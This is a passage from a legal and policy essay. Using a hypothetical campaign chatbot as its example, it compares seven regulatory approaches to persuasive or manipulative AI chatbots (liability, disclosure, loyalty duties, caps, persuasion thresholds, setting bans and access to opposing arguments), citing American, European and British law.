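American regulators already pursue practices of this kind. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a federal case that accused it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. The government could count the pages a customer had to click through to cancel, and doing so required no theory of manipulation.

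An approximate definition works well here because lawmakers use it to choose which practices to ban, while courts apply only the specific bans. This answers much of the vagueness objection. However, a list of banned practices can quickly go out of date if chatbots keep finding new tactics. Sunstein's approach also does little about Ruiz's chatbot, which doesn't take anyone's money. A lawmaker could add unlabelled campaign chatbots to the list, but that ban would be a disclosure rule.

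### Seven rules that leave method aside

Lawmakers who doubt that anyone can define manipulation have other options. The table shows how seven of them would treat Ruiz's chatbot.

| Rule | What happens to the chatbot | Who bears the burden | Free-speech objection | Does the line return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | It continues, since no voter suffers an injury that a court would recognize | Companies whose chatbots injure people | Fear of lawsuits may suppress useful advice | Yes, if "harm" includes being misled |
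| Limits on control over the supply of arguments | It continues up to a maximum number of conversations | Rich campaigns and large AI companies | The state would ration political speech | No, if the limit only counts messages |
| Disclosure of sponsor and goal | It continues with a label | The campaign | People would lose the right to speak anonymously | Only in the reason for the rule |
| Limits triggered by persuasive power | It continues unless tests show that it is too persuasive | Effective persuaders, honest or not | The state would punish speech for being convincing | Yes, if only "manipulative" power counts |
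| Duty of loyalty to the user | It continues if voters know that it works for Ruiz | Companies whose chatbots give advice | Officials would decide what good advice is | Yes, unless the duty only covers conflicts of interest |
| Ban by setting | It stops during the campaign | All candidates, especially little-known ones | The state would ban true political speech | Only in the choice of settings |
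| Access to opposing arguments | It has to link to the other candidates' arguments | The campaign | People would have to publish their opponents' views | Only if someone judges which arguments deserve a link |

Several of these rules would face serious challenges in American courts, which protect political speech more strongly than European courts do. Company policies don't face the same constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment restricts governments.

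### Liability and loyalty

Liability rules apply after a chatbot has hurt someone. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the words were speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling. In Europe, a new directive on defective products, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and covers medically recognized psychological injury.

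Courts have been reluctant to hold people liable for information. In 1991, an American appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court worried that authors would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every mistake.

Liability for harm also can't ignore method entirely. A restaurant critic who truthfully reports that she found a cockroach in her soup may put the owner out of business, and an honest doctor may cause a patient months of anxiety. Hardly anyone thinks either should pay compensation. So the law has to define which harms are wrongful, and if it counts harm from manipulation but not from honest persuasion, it needs the line. It can avoid this by covering only serious injuries that the company failed to take reasonable care to prevent, but then it doesn't apply to Ruiz, whose chatbot injures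 no one.

A duty of loyalty would apply before anyone is hurt. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those doctors have to patients and lawyers to clients. A bill introduced in North Carolina in 2025 included a duty of loyalty for chatbot companies. Under such a rule, a company that offers voters a general adviser couldn't secretly take Ruiz's money to favour her. But requiring her own campaign's chatbot to be loyal to voters who might prefer her opponent would be as odd as requiring the defense lawyer to be loyal to the prosecution.

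If loyalty means only avoiding conflicts of interest, a regulator can enforce it by checking who paid whom. That would stop the bribed adviser in the tram example without anyone judging its arguments. If loyalty means always serving the user's best interests, the earlier problems return, because a loyal adviser might leave out a frightening but misleading fact, as Breakey's surgeon does, or might think the user has a right to hear it. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019. They doubted that a company that earns money by keeping people online can be loyal to its users while serving its shareholders.

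### Labels, quantities and opposing arguments

Disclosure is the mildest of the seven rules. An EU regulation that took effect in October 2025 requires political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor and the election they concern. It covers messages that campaigns spread themselves, so it may well apply to Ruiz's chatbot. The AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI system. Since 2019, it has been illegal in California to use an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to influence their votes.

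The US Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules for election spending, most recently by a large majority in *Citizens United* (2010). But in 1995 it struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, in the case of a woman who had handed out her own against a school tax. So a disclosure rule for paid campaigns would probably be easier to defend than one for everyone who uses a chatbot. Disclosure rules can also have unintended effects. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with its new regulation, which may have hurt candidates who couldn't afford other ways of reaching voters.

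With a label, voters can allow for the chatbot's bias. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the chatbot is manipulative. People often support it because they think hidden influence is worse than open influence, which is how Susser and colleagues draw the line, but they could also support it simply because voters find it useful to know who is paying. However, a voter who knows that the chatbot works for Ruiz still doesn't know about the libraries.

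Guaranteed access to opposing arguments might help with that. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to present contrasting views on controversial issues. The Supreme Court upheld this "fairness doctrine" in 1969, partly because frequencies were limited, but in 1974 it struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply in newspapers. A chatbot on a website is more like a newspaper than a broadcaster, since anyone can start another website. The government has more freedom to set conditions on the AI it buys. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Officials then have to decide what counts as neutral, and people with different politics are unlikely to agree.

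A city could avoid some of this by requiring Ruiz's chatbot to link to a page written by each candidate on the ballot, so nobody would have to judge which views deserve a hearing. But the links would help only voters who follow them. In the tram example, a voter who ignored a link to the missing arguments would stay as overconfident as before.

Limiting the supply works even on voters who don't look any further. A city might allow each campaign 50,000 chatbot conversations, as Britain limits what candidates spend. A related measure, the European Media Freedom Act, has largely applied since August 2025 and requires EU countries to assess whether media mergers would threaten the variety of views available. Such rules need no theory of manipulation, because officials can count conversations or companies without reading any arguments. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck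 down limits on campaign spending and called the idea of restricting some speakers to strengthen others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". A cap on conversations would probably face the same objection.

### Power and setting

A limit based on persuasive power can restrict the wrong chatbots, though it seems well suited to AI because researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves people's opinions. In the British experiments, chatbots told to concentrate on facts were more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible, so a threshold set between them would restrict the first group but not the second. If Ruiz has a strong record, her chatbot might exceed the threshold just by describing that record accurately.

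To avoid this, regulators could subtract the effect of good arguments and limit only what remains. But they would then need to tell good arguments from other influences, which is the kind of distinction they hoped to do without. Google's threshold relies on the line through the word "manipulative", and OpenAI's old one relied on it through the idea of acting against one's natural interest. A threshold without such words makes more sense as a trigger for closer monitoring than as a ban, because monitoring a very persuasive model doesn't imply that it has done anything wrong.

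The constitutional objection is clear in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted how drug companies could use pharmacy records in marketing to doctors. The Court held that a state can't burden speech because it finds the speech "too persuasive".

Bans by setting require no measurement. Britain has long banned political advertising on television and radio, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning are a private version. They might stop Ruiz from building her chatbot on an OpenAI model, however honest the chatbot was, though she could look for another company's model. American law leaves less room for such bans. The Supreme Court struck down an Alabama ban on election-day editorials in 1966, but in 1992 it let Tennessee keep campaigners 100 feet from polling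 places.

Rules that protect children are easier to defend. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users they know are minors that they are talking to AI, and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. A bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act falls between these, banning AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty in ways that distort behaviour and cause significant harm.

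Officials can apply a setting-based ban without judging the method of persuasion, since they only have to check a user's age or the date of an election. Lawmakers do need a reason for choosing the setting, and they often say that children are less able to see through flattery or weigh arguments. That reason depends on a difference between weighing an argument and falling for something else. But using the difference this way is much less demanding than asking a court to classify each message, because people who disagree about the surgeon can still agree that seven-year-olds are easy to fool.

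The main drawback of rules that ignore method is that they restrict honest persuaders as much as dishonest ones. A cap on conversations or a ban during elections would treat Ruiz's chatbot the same as one that invented a criminal record for her opponent. Lawmakers could punish lies separately, which requires telling truth from falsehood but not a theory of manipulation. They could also combine the milder rules, requiring campaign chatbots to name their sponsor and link to their opponents, and forbidding general-purpose chatbots to take campaigns' money in secret. Both candidates could then make their case to voters, Ruiz about the budget and her opponent about the libraries.
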